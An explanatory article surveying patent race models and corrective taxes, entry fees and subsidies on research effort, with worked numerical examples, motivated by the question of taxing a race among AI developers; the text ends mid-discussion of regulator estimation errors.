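# Taxes on research effort in patent race models, and what they imply for taxing an AI race

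## What is a patent race, and what would a tax on research effort do?

A patent race is a contest in which firms spend on research towards the same discovery and the first to succeed takes most or all of the reward. Economists have built mathematical models of these contests since the 1970s, largely to find out whether competing firms do too much research or too little. A government could tax research if it thinks firms do too much, or subsidise it if it thinks they do too little. These models can support either policy, depending on their assumptions.

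When two drug companies are looking for the same compound, the one that finds it first gets the patent and sells the drug for years without competition. The other has spent its money for nothing, even if it was only a month behind. Real patent rules encourage this kind of race. Kitch pointed out in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* that most patent systems favour whoever files first, and that an application need only describe a version that works, however crude or unprofitable. Firms with similar resources that see the same opportunity will arrive at the invention at about the same time, so each has to fear coming second.

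### Effort, success and the prize

Research effort, written *x* and called research intensity in some papers, is what a firm spends on research per unit of time while the race lasts. Higher spending raises the firm's success rate, *h*, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. The patent race literature calls this the hazard rate, but "hazard" here does not mean danger. A firm working alone with a success rate of 0.2 a year waits five years on average. If a rival with the same rate joins in, the combined rate is 0.4, the average wait falls to two and a half years, and each firm has an even chance of winning.

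The private prize, *V*, is what winning is worth to the winning firm. The social value, *S*, is what the discovery is worth to society as a whole, before counting any possible catastrophe. Pollock (2008), in *The Economics of Knowledge*, reviewed the race models and found that they generally take both values as given, with *S* at least as large as *V*. The models also tend to assume that a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, so a firm that has been searching for nine years is no closer than one that started today. This is false of most research, but it keeps the mathematics manageable, and some models drop the assumption.

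Timing matters because money that arrives later is worth less today. At a discount rate *r*, a prize *V* that arrives at success rate *h* has a present value of *V* × *h*/(*h* + *r*), which is 80% of *V* when *h* is 0.2 and *r* is 5% a year.

The benchmark for every tax is the choice of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who sets research effort to maximise society's net gain. Suppose the drug is worth 100 million to society. The formula gives a present value of 80 million with one firm searching and 88.9 million with two. The second firm adds 8.9 million by bringing the same discovery forward by two and a half years on average, and the planner compares that gain with the change in total research spending. The firm instead considers its even chance of winning the whole prize.

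### Too little research, or too much?

The older view is that markets do too little research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons. First, research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Second, inventors cannot collect from everyone who benefits. For example, if tests show that a certain metal resists heat, another inventor may examine related metals without paying the first. Economists call a benefit that other firms or consumers receive without paying a spillover. Third, knowledge costs almost nothing to share once it exists, so any price on it keeps some users away.

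Arrow showed that even an inventor who can charge every user earns less than the invention could be worth to society. Suppose an invention cuts the unit cost of a product from 10 to 8 in a competitive industry that sells 100 units a year. The inventor can charge a royalty of at most 2 a unit, since firms could otherwise go back to the old method, and so earns 200 a year while buyers still pay 10. If buyers would want 120 units at a price of 8, the extra sales would raise the total benefit to about 220. When an invention cuts costs much further, the inventor's most profitable royalty brings the price below 10, so buyers also get part of the gain. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance research.

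Arrow's inventor, however, has no rival a month behind. Yoram Barzel considered such rivals in 1968, in *Optimal Timing of Innovations*. In a passage that Pollock quotes, he argued that "competition between potential innovators to obtain priority rights" can lead firms to apply discoveries prematurely. Haddock, in *First Possession versus Optimal Timing*, adapted Barzel's numbers to frontier land. A farmer's resources earn 200 a year in the East. On an unclaimed western plot they would earn less at first, but the amount rises by 10 every year and reaches 200 in year *t*, which is the best time to move. Because the first settler keeps the land for good, somebody will move a year early to secure it, when it yields 190, and somebody else will move the year before that, when it yields 180. At a discount rate of 10%, this competition leads to settlement ten years before *t*, when the plot yields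 only 100. Compared with staying in the East, the losses before year *t* and the gains afterwards are both worth 1,100 when valued in that year, so the race uses up the whole benefit of moving west.

That is an extreme case, because Haddock's settlers all know how the value will grow, there are plenty of them, and their title lasts forever. Patents expire, which leaves less surplus to race for, and Haddock argued that this is a good reason to limit their term.

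Hirshleifer reached a similar suspicion by a different argument in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In his simplest example, everyone owns a claim to 200 units of corn if, say, the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. A person who alone learns that the weather will be good can sell the claim to bad-weather corn, which the neighbours don't know is worthless, and buy enough good-weather corn from them to end up with 333 units. No more corn grows, so the whole gain is a transfer. Inventors can profit in the same way. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent years trying to protect the patent, largely without success. He could instead have speculated on how his machine would change the price of cotton and of the land that grew it.

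In Hirshleifer's model, people gain by trading on knowledge before others have it. The model contains no race to innovate first, so it supports Barzel only indirectly. Hirshleifer concluded that these gains remove any presumption that firms do too little research, but he did not claim that firms always do too much, and he called his own position on patent protection agnostic. The formal race models that followed found cases of both too much and too little research.

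Governments that buy research have faced the same trade-off. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation recalled how the US Army Air Corps chose combat aircraft before the Second World War. Each company built prototypes with its own money, the Air Corps tested them at Dayton, and the winner got a production contract while "the losers lost their stake". The best aircraft won, rather than the earliest, but companies duplicated spending as they do in a patent race. Once a new vehicle cost between half a billion and two billion dollars to develop, the Air Force switched to picking a winner from drawings and paying for the development. Hitch thought this far from ideal, partly because the winner no longer faced competition.

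### What a corrective tax does

According to Kitch, Barzel compared technological opportunities with fisheries, public roads and pools of oil. All are common pools, which nobody owns and where whoever gets there first takes what is there. A crowded fishery is the simplest example of how a tax can help, and the FAO, the food and agriculture agency of the United Nations, has published a model of one that uses only a few numbers.

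In a hypothetical fishery, hiring a boat for the season costs the equivalent of 4 tonnes of fish, and when *n* boats are out, each lands 10 − 0.1*n* tonnes. With 30 boats, each lands 7 tonnes. A 31st boat would land 6.9 tonnes, more than its hire cost, so its owner sends it out. But it reduces the catch of each of the other 30 boats by 0.1 tonnes, or 3 tonnes in all, so the total catch rises by only 3.9 tonnes, less than the cost of hiring the boat. Owners ignore the loss to other boats, so boats keep arriving until there are 60, each landing 4 tonnes and making no profit. With 30 boats, the total surplus would have been 90 tonnes.

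If every boat is taxed 3 tonnes, the 31st boat costs its owner 7 tonnes and lands 6.9, so it stays in port. This is a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax (after the economist A. C. Pigou), which is set so that the private cost of an action equals its cost to society.

The right charge per boat depends on how many owners there are. If there are two fleets, each owner already takes into account the fish his own boats take from one another. In the FAO model, the two fleets send out 40 boats between them instead of 60, and a charge of 1.5 tonnes a boat is enough to reduce that to 30. A race between two firms may likewise need a different tax from a race among twenty.

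Setting such a charge takes information, and Haddock thought this was a serious objection. He considered a tax on western farms that would rise exactly as fast as the land's value, but preferred that the government claim the land and auction it. Officials would struggle to distinguish a general rise in land values from the effects of a farmer's own improvements, and the public would struggle to check the officials. Pollock asked why a planner who knew enough to set ideal taxes and subsidies on research would not fund the research directly.

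The fishery example suggests that precision matters less than these objections imply. A charge of 2 tonnes leaves 40 boats and a charge of 4 leaves 20, and either produces a surplus of 80 out of a possible 90, compared with zero when there is no charge. A charge that is a third too low or too high therefore loses only a ninth of the possible surplus. Taxing an activity that should be subsidized, or the reverse, would do much more harm, and economists dispute which of the two research needs. In research, the counterpart of the stolen fish is business stealing, the part of a firm's gain from faster research that is only a loss to its rivals. But a laboratory that publishes or sells a discovery often benefits other laboratories and customers too, whereas a boat that lands a fish gives nothing to the other boats.

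### Four instruments

Governments can change the terms of a race in several ways. Suppose drug company A spends 10 million a year for five years and wins a prize of 100 million, while company B spends 6 million a year over those years and loses.

| Instrument | Company A (spends 50 million, wins) | Company B (spends 30 million, loses) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort tax of 20% | pays 10 million | pays 6 million |
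| Entry fee of 8 million | pays 8 million | pays 8 million |
| Prize tax of 20% | pays 20 million | pays nothing |
| Research subsidy of 20% | receives 10 million | receives 6 million |

An effort tax is proportional to research effort, and a firm owes it whether or not it wins. Under the 20% rate above, another million of research costs a company 1.2 million. An entry fee is a fixed charge for taking part, however much the firm then spends. It may lead a company to stay out, but once a company has paid it, another million of research still costs it a million. The charge on fishing boats works as both when each owner has one boat, and as an effort tax when an owner has a fleet.

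A prize tax falls on what the winner receives, with no deduction for research costs, whereas an ordinary profits tax lets firms subtract what they spent. In this example, it cuts the prize from 100 million to 80 million, so every company has less to race for, even one that loses and pays no tax. A prize tax that is too high can stop the search altogether. Haddock imagined a fifteenth-century monarch who announces that taxes will make any newly discovered land no more attractive than land already known. The monarch's subjects then hardly bother to explore.

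A research subsidy is a negative tax on effort. It lowers the cost of research for every firm in the race, whether or not the firm wins. It makes sense when the spillovers Arrow described, where others benefit from a firm's research, outweigh the harm from the rush to be first that Barzel described.

AI developers also race for a commercial prize, and Arrow's and Barzel's arguments both apply to them. Their speed may also raise the risk of an accident or misuse severe enough to harm every developer and everyone else, a risk that neither Arrow nor Barzel considered. If this risk is real, is a tax on research effort a sensible response, and how large would the tax have to be?

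## Why do racing firms spend too much on research?

Unlike the settlers in Haddock's example, who knew exactly what the land would yield each year, researchers seldom know when they will succeed. Around 1980, economists began to model races in which the discovery comes at a random time. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) names three of these models as the earliest and most influential: those of Glenn Loury, of Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, and of Tom Lee and Louis Wilde. In all three, firms overspend if the winner takes everything and the prize is as large as the discovery's value to society. The models differ on how a firm reacts when another joins the race because they make different assumptions about when firms pay for their research.

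### Paying for research at the start

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for all its research at the start of the race. The payment buys a success rate *h* that stays constant throughout the race. The firm's time to success then follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it has succeeded by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*). If *h* is 0.5 a year, this chance is 39% after one year and 63% after two.

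Let *a* be the combined success rate of the firm's rivals. The firm beats them with probability *h*/(*h* + *a*), and its expected winnings, discounted to the start of the race, are *V* × *h*/(*r* + *h* + *a*). A higher *a* reduces these winnings in the same way as a higher discount rate *r*, because each year that passes gives rivals another chance to take the prize. The firm raises *h* until the cost of a small further increase equals what it adds to expected winnings.

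Suppose the prize is 1, the discount rate is 0.1 and a success rate of *h* costs a single payment of *h*²/2, so that doubling the rate costs four times as much. If two firms race, each chooses a success rate of 0.50. If three race, each chooses 0.46, and if ten race, each chooses 0.30. A newcomer makes it less likely that any one firm's money will pay off, so each firm spends less. All the same, the combined success rate rises from 1.0 with two firms to 3.0 with ten, and the expected wait falls from a year to four months. (A firm much faster than all its rivals put together would respond to extra competition by spending more, but identical firms are never in that position once there are at least two of them.)

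Loury found two distortions. The first is that each firm spends too much, because it ignores the expected profit its rivals lose when it speeds up. With two firms, a planner who also values the discovery at 1 would have each firm choose a success rate of 0.26 instead of 0.50.

The second distortion is that too many firms enter. If research has diminishing returns from the first dollar, every entrant can expect some profit, so entry never stops. If a laboratory has to reach a certain size before it works efficiently, entry stops at a finite number of firms, but only when expected profits have fallen to zero.

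### Too many laboratories

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied entry in a similar race. According to Vickers, they made the simplifying assumption that each firm treats the industry's total success rate as given, much as a small farmer treats the price of wheat as given. With free entry, each laboratory then operates at the size that minimizes the cost per unit of success rate. A planner would choose the same size, so any inefficiency comes from the number of laboratories.

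A numerical example shows how much racing firms can overspend. Suppose each laboratory costs 0.04, paid once, and has a success rate of 0.1 a year. The prize is again 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. With *n* laboratories, the discovery has a present value of *n*/(*n* + 1), and each laboratory's expected share is 1/(*n* + 1).

A planner would stop at four laboratories. With four, the discovery has a present value of 0.80, and a fifth would raise this to 0.833, a gain of 0.033 for a cost of 0.04. But the owner of the fifth laboratory expects to win 0.167. Only 0.033 of that is new value, and the other 0.133 is lost by the first four, whose expected winnings drop from 0.20 to 0.167 each. The fifth laboratory therefore opens, and others follow until there are 24 and each owner expects to win only the 0.04 the laboratory cost. The expected wait falls from two and a half years to five months, but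 the laboratories together cost 0.96, the full present value of the discovery, so the race uses up the whole gain, as it did with Haddock's settlers.

In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, the market can have more laboratories than a planner would choose, or fewer. In the numerical case above, a planner would choose 24 laboratories if the discovery were worth about 25 times as much to society as to the winner.

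### Paying until someone wins

A firm that hires chemists for a research project pays their salaries until the project ends, rather than all upfront. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), a reformulation of Loury's paper of the same title, each firm pays a fixed cost to set up and then a yearly cost until some firm succeeds.

As an example, suppose two firms are in a race of this kind, with no set-up cost. The prize *V* and the discovery's value to society *S* are both 1, and the discount rate is 0.1 a year. A success rate of *h* costs a firm *h*²/2 a year. If 1 stands for 100 million dollars, a success rate of 0.2 costs 2 million a year and a rate of 0.4 costs 8 million.

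In each year of the race, a firm has expected winnings of *hV* and pays *h*²/2. This goes on until one of the two firms succeeds, which happens at a combined rate of 2*h*. With discounting at rate *r*, the firm's place in the race is therefore worth

*W* = (*hV* − *h*²/2) / (*r* + 2*h*).

Now suppose one firm considers a slightly higher success rate, which gives it an extra 1% chance of succeeding this year. Success would bring in *V*. It would also end the race, and the firm would give up its place, which is worth *W*. The extra chance is thus worth 1% of *V* − *W*. It costs 1% of *h*, because when the yearly cost is *h*²/2, each small addition to the success rate costs *h* times that addition. The firm keeps adding speed until the gain and the cost are equal:

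*V* − *W* = *h*.

With *V* = 1, this means *W* = 1 − *h*. Putting that into the formula for *W* gives 1.5*h*² − 0.9*h* − 0.1 = 0, and the positive solution is *h* = 0.696. A place in the race is therefore worth *W* = 0.304 to each firm.

The planner does the same sum for both firms together. Success brings society *S*, but it ends the race for both firms, whose places are worth 2*W*. The planner's rule is therefore

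*S* − 2*W* = *h*,

which leads to *h*² + 0.1*h* − 0.1 = 0 and a success rate of 0.270 for each firm. This is how the two outcomes compare:

| | Racing firms | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of each firm, per year | 0.696 | 0.270 |
| Expected wait for the discovery | 0.72 years | 1.85 years |
| Spending by both firms, per year | 0.484 | 0.073 |
| Present value of the discovery | 0.933 | 0.844 |
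| Present value of all spending | 0.325 | 0.114 |
| Net value to both firms together | 0.608 | 0.730 |

The firms spend almost seven times as much per year as the planner would. Their race is shorter, so the present value of their total spending is a little under three times the planner's. The extra 0.211 of spending brings the discovery about 14 months sooner, which is worth 0.089 to society. The race therefore wastes 0.122, about a sixth of the value the planner could have achieved.

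The two rules differ by a single *W* because of business stealing. When one firm succeeds, the value of the other firm's place in the race falls from 0.304 to zero, and the winner has no reason to count that loss. The winner gains 0.696, but society gains only 0.392, because 0.304 of the winner's gain is the loser's loss. Business stealing therefore accounts for 44% of what a firm gains from being faster in this race. The planner cuts effort below 0.392, to 0.270, because spending less on research makes a place in the race more valuable, which increases the loss from ending it.

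Both firms would be better off if they slowed down together. If both kept to a success rate of 0.270, each firm's place in the race would be worth 0.365 instead of 0.304. But once one firm has slowed down, the other does best with a success rate of 0.57, which raises the value of its own place to 0.43 and lowers the slower firm's to 0.25. An agreement to slow down would therefore need some way to stop either firm from speeding up again.

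A firm with no rival cannot push anyone else out of the race, so in the same example it chooses a success rate of 0.358, the same rate a planner with one laboratory would choose. The project is then worth 0.642, more than the 0.608 the two racing firms achieve together. A planner in charge of both laboratories would get 0.730, so the second laboratory adds value, but less than the rivalry between the firms destroys.

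In models that Jennifer Reinganum published in 1981 and 1982, firms can vary their research effort over time, and they increase it as the race goes on. Vickers traced this to her assumptions that the race had a fixed final date and that research costs were discounted but the prize was not. When he discounted both and moved the final date to infinity, effort became constant and equal to the level in Lee and Wilde's race. The firms then face the same choice every day until one succeeds, so they have no reason to change their effort.

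### How firms react to more rivals

In Lee and Wilde's race, more rivals make each firm research faster, the opposite of what Loury found. The table shows both versions for the same prize and discount rate. The cost *h*²/2 is a single payment in Loury's version and a yearly one in Lee and Wilde's, so only the trends are comparable, not the levels. "Outlay" is the present value of one firm's expected spending.

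| Number of firms | Single payment: success rate of each | Single payment: outlay of each | Yearly payment: success rate of each | Yearly payment: outlay of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In Loury's race, each firm pays the whole amount up front, so a new rival reduces a firm's expected winnings but not its bill, and speed becomes less worth paying for. When firms pay by the year, a new rival also shortens how long each firm has to pay. This reduces the expected bill in the same proportion as the expected winnings, so crowding by itself no longer discourages research. The firm's spending then depends on the rule *V* − *W* = *h*. A place in the race is worth 0.30 with one rival but only 0.05 with nine. With nine rivals, a firm that succeeds gives up very little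 by ending the race, so success is worth nearly the full prize and the firm will pay more per year to achieve it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vickers objected to calling them opposites, since one concerns total spending and the other spending per year. He cited Reinganum's observation that a firm's total spending can fall as rivals join Lee and Wilde's race, because the race ends sooner. Here, each of ten firms spends faster than it would if there were only two, but expects to spend less than a third as much in total.

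Real projects have both upfront and ongoing costs. Vickers sketched a model in which a firm buys equipment at the start and pays researchers until someone wins. The races of Loury and of Lee and Wilde are its two extremes. He showed that if more rivals joined, each firm's use of equipment and researchers would rise or fall together, but he could not determine which, even after some simplifying assumptions.

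Lee and Wilde listed four of Loury's conclusions and found that two hold under either assumption about how firms pay for research. For a given number of firms, each does more research than is best for society, and free entry brings in too many firms. These two conclusions about waste matter more for a tax than the two that change. One of those is the effect of more rivals on each firm's spending. The other is the size of firms after free entry. Under Loury's assumption, firms end up smaller than the size at which research is cheapest, and under Lee and Wilde's they end up larger.

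We can check the second of these in the two-firm example by adding a set-up cost of 0.1 per firm and letting anyone enter. A fifth firm expects entry to be worth 0.108, so it pays the 0.1 and joins. A sixth would expect only 0.089, so it stays out. After set-up costs, the five firms together are left with 0.04. A single firm would have been left with 0.54, which is the most a planner could achieve with any number of laboratories.

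### What the overspending depends on

*The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989), a survey of patent race models, sets out the assumptions shared by the versions with identical firms. Two of these are that the first firm to succeed gets the whole reward and that nobody else gains anything from its research. In practice, the second firm to find a drug may earn something, for instance by selling a close copy, and this can reverse the result that firms spend too much on research.

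*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) compares the success rates two firms choose separately with those that would maximise their joint profit. It uses the same kind of yearly cost as above and assumes that society gains exactly what the two firms gain. In the first example, the winner gets 0.23, the loser gets nothing and the discount rate is 5%. Each firm chooses a success rate of 0.167, when 0.085 would be best for the two together. In the second example, the loser can copy the winner at once and for free, so both get 0.23. Each firm then chooses 0.073, when 0.129 would be best. They do too little research in this case because each firm's research also brings its rival closer to a reward, so each is tempted to leave the research to the other.

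For cases between these extremes, Doraszelski proved that firms do too much research if the loser's reward is worth less than a place in the race, and too little if it is worth more. The reasoning is the same as before, since a firm that succeeds makes its rival better off if losing is worth more than still being in the race. In the two-firm example with a winner's prize of 1, firms overspend if the loser gets less than about 0.64 and underspend if the loser gets more. Overspending therefore doesn't require a winner-takes-all prize, only that losing be a good deal worse than winning.

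Another assumption is that success rates add up, so two equal laboratories make the discovery twice as fast as one. This overstates the benefit of a second laboratory if both are trying the same approach and will fail for the same reasons. Vickers studied races in which the firms' luck is partly shared. The more they share it, the fewer firms take part, although the effort of those that do can rise or fall. Müller and Upmann (2026), in *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*, let the combined success rate rise more or less than proportionally with the number of firms, and this property of the technology partly determines whether firms rush to invest. When an extra firm adds less than its share, the first to invest has an advantage, so firms pre-empt each other, investing earlier than they would like because a rival might move first. When firms' efforts strengthen each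 other enough, that advantage disappears and they invest at the same time.

Finally, the comparison with the planner assumed that *S* is no larger than *V*. The firms' decisions don't depend on *S*, so if the discovery is worth more to society than to the winner, the firms stay at 0.696 while the planner's preferred rate rises. If the gap is large enough, racing firms do too little research. In *Innovation*, a survey of the economics of the subject, Bryan and Williams (2021) accept Loury's argument that inventors ignore how their research lowers the expected returns of others. They reserve the term "business stealing" for a second source of waste, such as when a barely improved heart drug takes most of the market from existing ones. They report that, even after allowing for both, studies of actual research spending have found much higher returns to society than to the firms that pay for it.

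## What tax would correct the overspending, and how large would it be?

In the two-firm example, each firm chooses a success rate of 0.696 a year, while a planner would choose 0.270 for each. A government that cannot set the firms' research budgets can instead make research expensive enough that each firm chooses 0.270.

### The rate for two firms

An effort tax at rate *t* raises the yearly cost of research from *h*²/2 to (1 + *t*)*h*²/2. A place in the race is then worth

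*W* = (*hV* − (1 + *t*)*h*²/2) / (*r* + 2*h*).

Success still brings the firm *V* and still costs it *W*, because the race is over. But each small addition to the success rate now costs (1 + *t*)*h* times that addition, so the firm stops adding speed when

*V* − *W* = (1 + *t*)*h*.

With *V* = 1, putting the formula for *W* into this rule gives

1 + *t* = (*r* + *h*) / (*h*(*r* + 1.5*h*)).

The government wants *h* to be 0.270, and *r* is 0.1. The numerator is then 0.370 and the denominator is 0.136, so 1 + *t* is 2.71. The right tax is therefore 171% of research spending. With the tax, a researcher with a salary of 100,000 dollars a year costs the firm 271,000 dollars.

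If one unit of money is 100 million dollars, each firm spent 24.2 million a year on research before the tax. With the tax, it spends 3.6 million a year on research and pays 6.2 million in tax. The tax rate is very high, but the firm's total yearly spending falls by more than half because it does much less research.

The tax lowers the combined value of the two firms' places in the race from 60.8 million to 53.5 million, a loss of 7.3 million. The present value of the expected tax revenue is 19.5 million. The government could therefore compensate both firms in full at the start of the race and keep 12.2 million, exactly the amount wasted in the untaxed race.

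### Why the rate is so high

Pigou's principle is to charge each firm for the harm it does to others. At the planner's speed, a place in the race is worth 0.365 to each firm before tax. If one firm buys an extra 1% chance of succeeding this year, its rival faces an extra 1% chance of losing that place, an expected loss of 0.00365. The research behind the extra chance costs 0.00270. The harm to the rival is therefore 135% of the research cost and accounts for most of the tax.

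The other 36 percentage points come from a side effect of the tax. A firm pays the tax for as long as the race lasts, which makes its place in the race less valuable and gives it a stronger incentive to end the race sooner. The present value of each firm's expected tax bill is 0.098, which lowers the value of its place from 0.365 to 0.267. The government has to set a higher rate to offset this incentive. A rate of 135% would be enough if the government returned the revenue to the two firms during the race, in equal yearly payments that were fixed in advance and did not depend on what each firm spent.

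The rate also looks high because it applies to research spending, which is small compared with the prize, so only a high rate would change the firms' decisions. A 63% tax on the prize would slow them by the same amount.

Much lower rates still achieve a good deal. The last column below gives the share of the 12.2 million that each rate recovers.

| Effort tax | Success rate of each firm | Expected wait | Share of the waste recovered |
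|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.7 years | 0% |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.9 years | 36% |
| 50% | 0.47 | 1.1 years | 68% |
| 100% | 0.36 | 1.4 years | 92% |
| 171% | 0.27 | 1.9 years | 100% |
| 400% | 0.15 | 3.3 years | 72% |

The first few percentage points of tax reduce waste the most because untaxed firms research much faster than the planner would choose. Their last bit of speed is expensive and brings the discovery forward very little. Near the planner's speed, a little more or less research hardly changes the total. A government that thought a 171% tax politically impossible could therefore set it at 50% and avoid two thirds of the waste.

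### More firms and more patient ones

The formula for *n* firms is

1 + *t* = (*r* + (*n* − 1)*h*) / (*h*(*r* + (*n* − ½)*h*)),

where *h* is again the planner's choice for each firm. The table uses the same prize and the same costs, and still no set-up cost.

| Firms | Discount rate | Success rate without tax | Planner's success rate | Effort tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0% |
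| 2 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.27 | 171% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.23 | 266% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.89 | 0.18 | 398% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.13 | 622% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.68 | 0.20 | 257% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 111% |

The tax rate is higher with ten firms than with two because winning does more harm and research costs less. The winner ends the race for nine rivals instead of one. Each rival's place in the race is worth less than it would be with two firms, but the nine places together are worth more. A planner with ten laboratories also wants each to work slowly, and research is cheaper at low speeds. Likewise, in the fishery, a fleet owner with one rival needed a smaller charge per boat than an owner with one boat among many.

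Lowering the discount rate to 5% affects the planner much more than the firms. Society loses less by waiting, so the planner cuts each firm's pace from 0.27 to 0.20. The firms barely respond, because each is worried about its rival, which is as much of a threat as before. A lower discount rate therefore calls for a higher tax.

The size of the tax also depends on when firms pay for research. In Loury's version of the race, where firms pay for everything at the start, the tax that brings two firms down from 0.50 to the planner's 0.26 is (*n* − 1)*h*/*r*, with *h* at the planner's level, or 260%. If research is a running cost instead, the tax for the same two-firm race is 171%.

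### When anyone can join

So far the number of firms has been fixed. If anyone can enter, the government must correct both the speed of each firm and the number of firms, and the effort tax is a poor tool for correcting the number.

Suppose every firm must spend 0.05, or 5 million dollars, on a laboratory before it can start, and then pays the same yearly cost as before. A planner would build two laboratories and run each at 0.27, which leaves a net value of 0.630 after set-up costs. One laboratory would leave 0.592 and three would leave 0.623. Without any policy, ten firms enter. The tenth expects its place in the race to be worth 0.052 before set-up costs, slightly more than its laboratory costs. After set-up costs, the ten firms together have a net value of 0.02.

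With the 171% tax, ten firms still enter. The tax makes research more expensive for each firm but also slows its rivals. These effects nearly cancel, so being one of ten firms in the race is worth 0.051 instead of 0.052. The firms do work much more slowly, which raises the net value, counting the tax revenue, to 0.30. But society still pays for ten laboratories, eight more than it needs.

A higher rate would eventually keep some firms out, but it would slow the rest too much. An effort tax alone can achieve a net value of at most about 0.41, with eight firms and a rate above 1,300%.

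An entry fee directly limits the number of firms. If each firm must pay 0.15 to take part, a third firm would lose money by joining, so two enter.

| Policy | Firms | Success rate of each | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Effort tax of 171% | 10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Entry fee of 0.15 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Entry fee of 0.26 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Effort tax of 171% and entry fee of 0.15 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

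Only the fee and the effort tax together reach the planner's result, but here the fee alone falls just 0.04 short. A government that could use only the fee would set it high enough to leave a single firm, which needs no effort tax. The effort tax matters more when laboratories are cheap. If each costs 0.02, the planner wants four of them and gets 0.72, while a fee alone achieves at most 0.62.

Instead of setting a fee, the government could announce the effort tax and then auction two licences. It would not have to calculate the right amount in advance, but it would still have to decide how many licences to sell.

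If firms cannot vary their effort, an effort tax is the same as an entry fee, so a single instrument is enough. In the earlier example, where laboratories had a fixed size and each cost 0.04, a planner wanted four and the market built 24. A tax of between 317% and 400% on the cost of a laboratory would stop the fifth from opening without driving out the fourth.

The entry problem also arises in ordinary markets. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, considered firms that pay a set-up cost and then sell identical products. A new firm takes some of its sales from existing firms. It gains from those sales, but society already had most of the benefit. In their example with a simple demand curve, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. They suggested an entry tax, such as a licensing fee.

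Mankiw and Whinston's planner can limit the number of firms but cannot change how they behave after entry, which corresponds to an entry fee without an effort tax. The waste in their market is also much smaller than the number of extra firms suggests, since having seven firms instead of three loses 7.8% of the largest surplus the market could produce. Their firms all sell something, whereas nine of the ten laboratories in the race above end up with nothing. Mankiw and Whinston also found that entry can be too low when firms sell different products and customers like variety. The research equivalent would be laboratories that follow different approaches, which the simple race leaves out.

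### What economists have recommended

The corrective tax can be derived from the race models in a few lines of algebra, but the best-known early papers barely discuss it. In Loury's model, the tax would charge each firm for the expected profit its rivals lose when it speeds up its research. Lee and Wilde's summary of Loury lists four major conclusions, none of which is a policy proposal.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, made no comparison with a planner and proposed no tax. The policy in her model is patent protection. The first firm to succeed earns one reward, and firms that immediately copy it earn another. If the copiers' reward rises, every firm does less research at every moment before the final date of the race. She concluded that perfect patent protection speeds up invention and that, under such protection, each firm works faster when it has more rivals.

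Both results concern speed, and more speed is harmful in a race that is already too fast. Someone who combined Reinganum's model with Loury's welfare argument might conclude that weaker patents can partly replace a tax, though Reinganum did not. Two years later, in *Practical implications of game theoretic models of R&D* (1984), she asked what practical use the race models had, but left out their "normative conclusions" for lack of space. Her 1989 survey is her fullest treatment of the subject, but policy is not one of its four main topics, which are races between identical firms, races between an established firm and newcomers, licensing and joint ventures, and the spread of finished inventions.

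Policy became a subject of its own at the end of the 1980s, in papers such as Dixit's *A General Model of R & D Competition and Policy* (1988). In *Strategic R&D Policy*, Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989) extended Lee and Wilde's race model to study government intervention, using a subsidy for research effort as their example. They traced the outcome of a race to two forces, the profit a firm can gain by innovating and the threat it faces if its rival innovates first.

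The clearest case for a tax comes from *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Battles for Monopoly* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1992), which models an export market where the winner of a research contest becomes the only seller. In one version, a patent race, the first firm to make the discovery gets a patent that never expires. A government that cares only about its own country has a reason to subsidise research, because a home firm that wins takes its profits from abroad. But if the country has more than one firm in the race, each also takes expected profits from the others, which gives the government what Bagwell and Staiger called a "corrective incentive to tax R&D". They expected a subsidy to be attractive when few domestic firms take part.

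In the running example, the 171% tax is therefore right for a country with both firms. If the firms are in different countries, each government counts its own firm's gains but has no reason to count the foreign firm's losses. Neither would tax, although the two countries together would be better off if both did.

Bagwell and Staiger's argument for a tax holds whether research brings the discovery forward or only makes its date less predictable. Research that makes the date less predictable can still help a firm win, because only the earliest discovery counts. The argument is less robust in industries where several firms stay in business after the research ends. Staiger and Bagwell (1990), in *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Oligopolistic Industries*, found that a country with several firms should still tax research that tends to lower their costs, but should subsidise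 research that makes costs more variable without changing the average. They concluded that the right policy depends above all on what the research does, which a government may not know beforehand.

### What a regulator has to know

To calculate the tax, a regulator needs to know the private prize, the discovery's value to society, the cost of research at different speeds, the discount rate and the number of firms. None of these is easy to observe, and the firms have reasons to misreport several of them.

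The next table shows what happens in the two-firm example if the regulator gets only one input to the tax formula wrong. The firms respond to the resulting tax according to the true numbers. "Recovered" is again the share of the 12.2 million of waste that the tax eliminates.

| Input | Tax if the regulator's estimate is half the true value | Recovered | Tax if the estimate is one and a half times the true value | Recovered |
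|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private prize | 36% | 55% | 307% | 87% |
| Social value | 323% | 85% | 112% | 95% |
| Cost of research | 257% | 94% | 134% | 98% |
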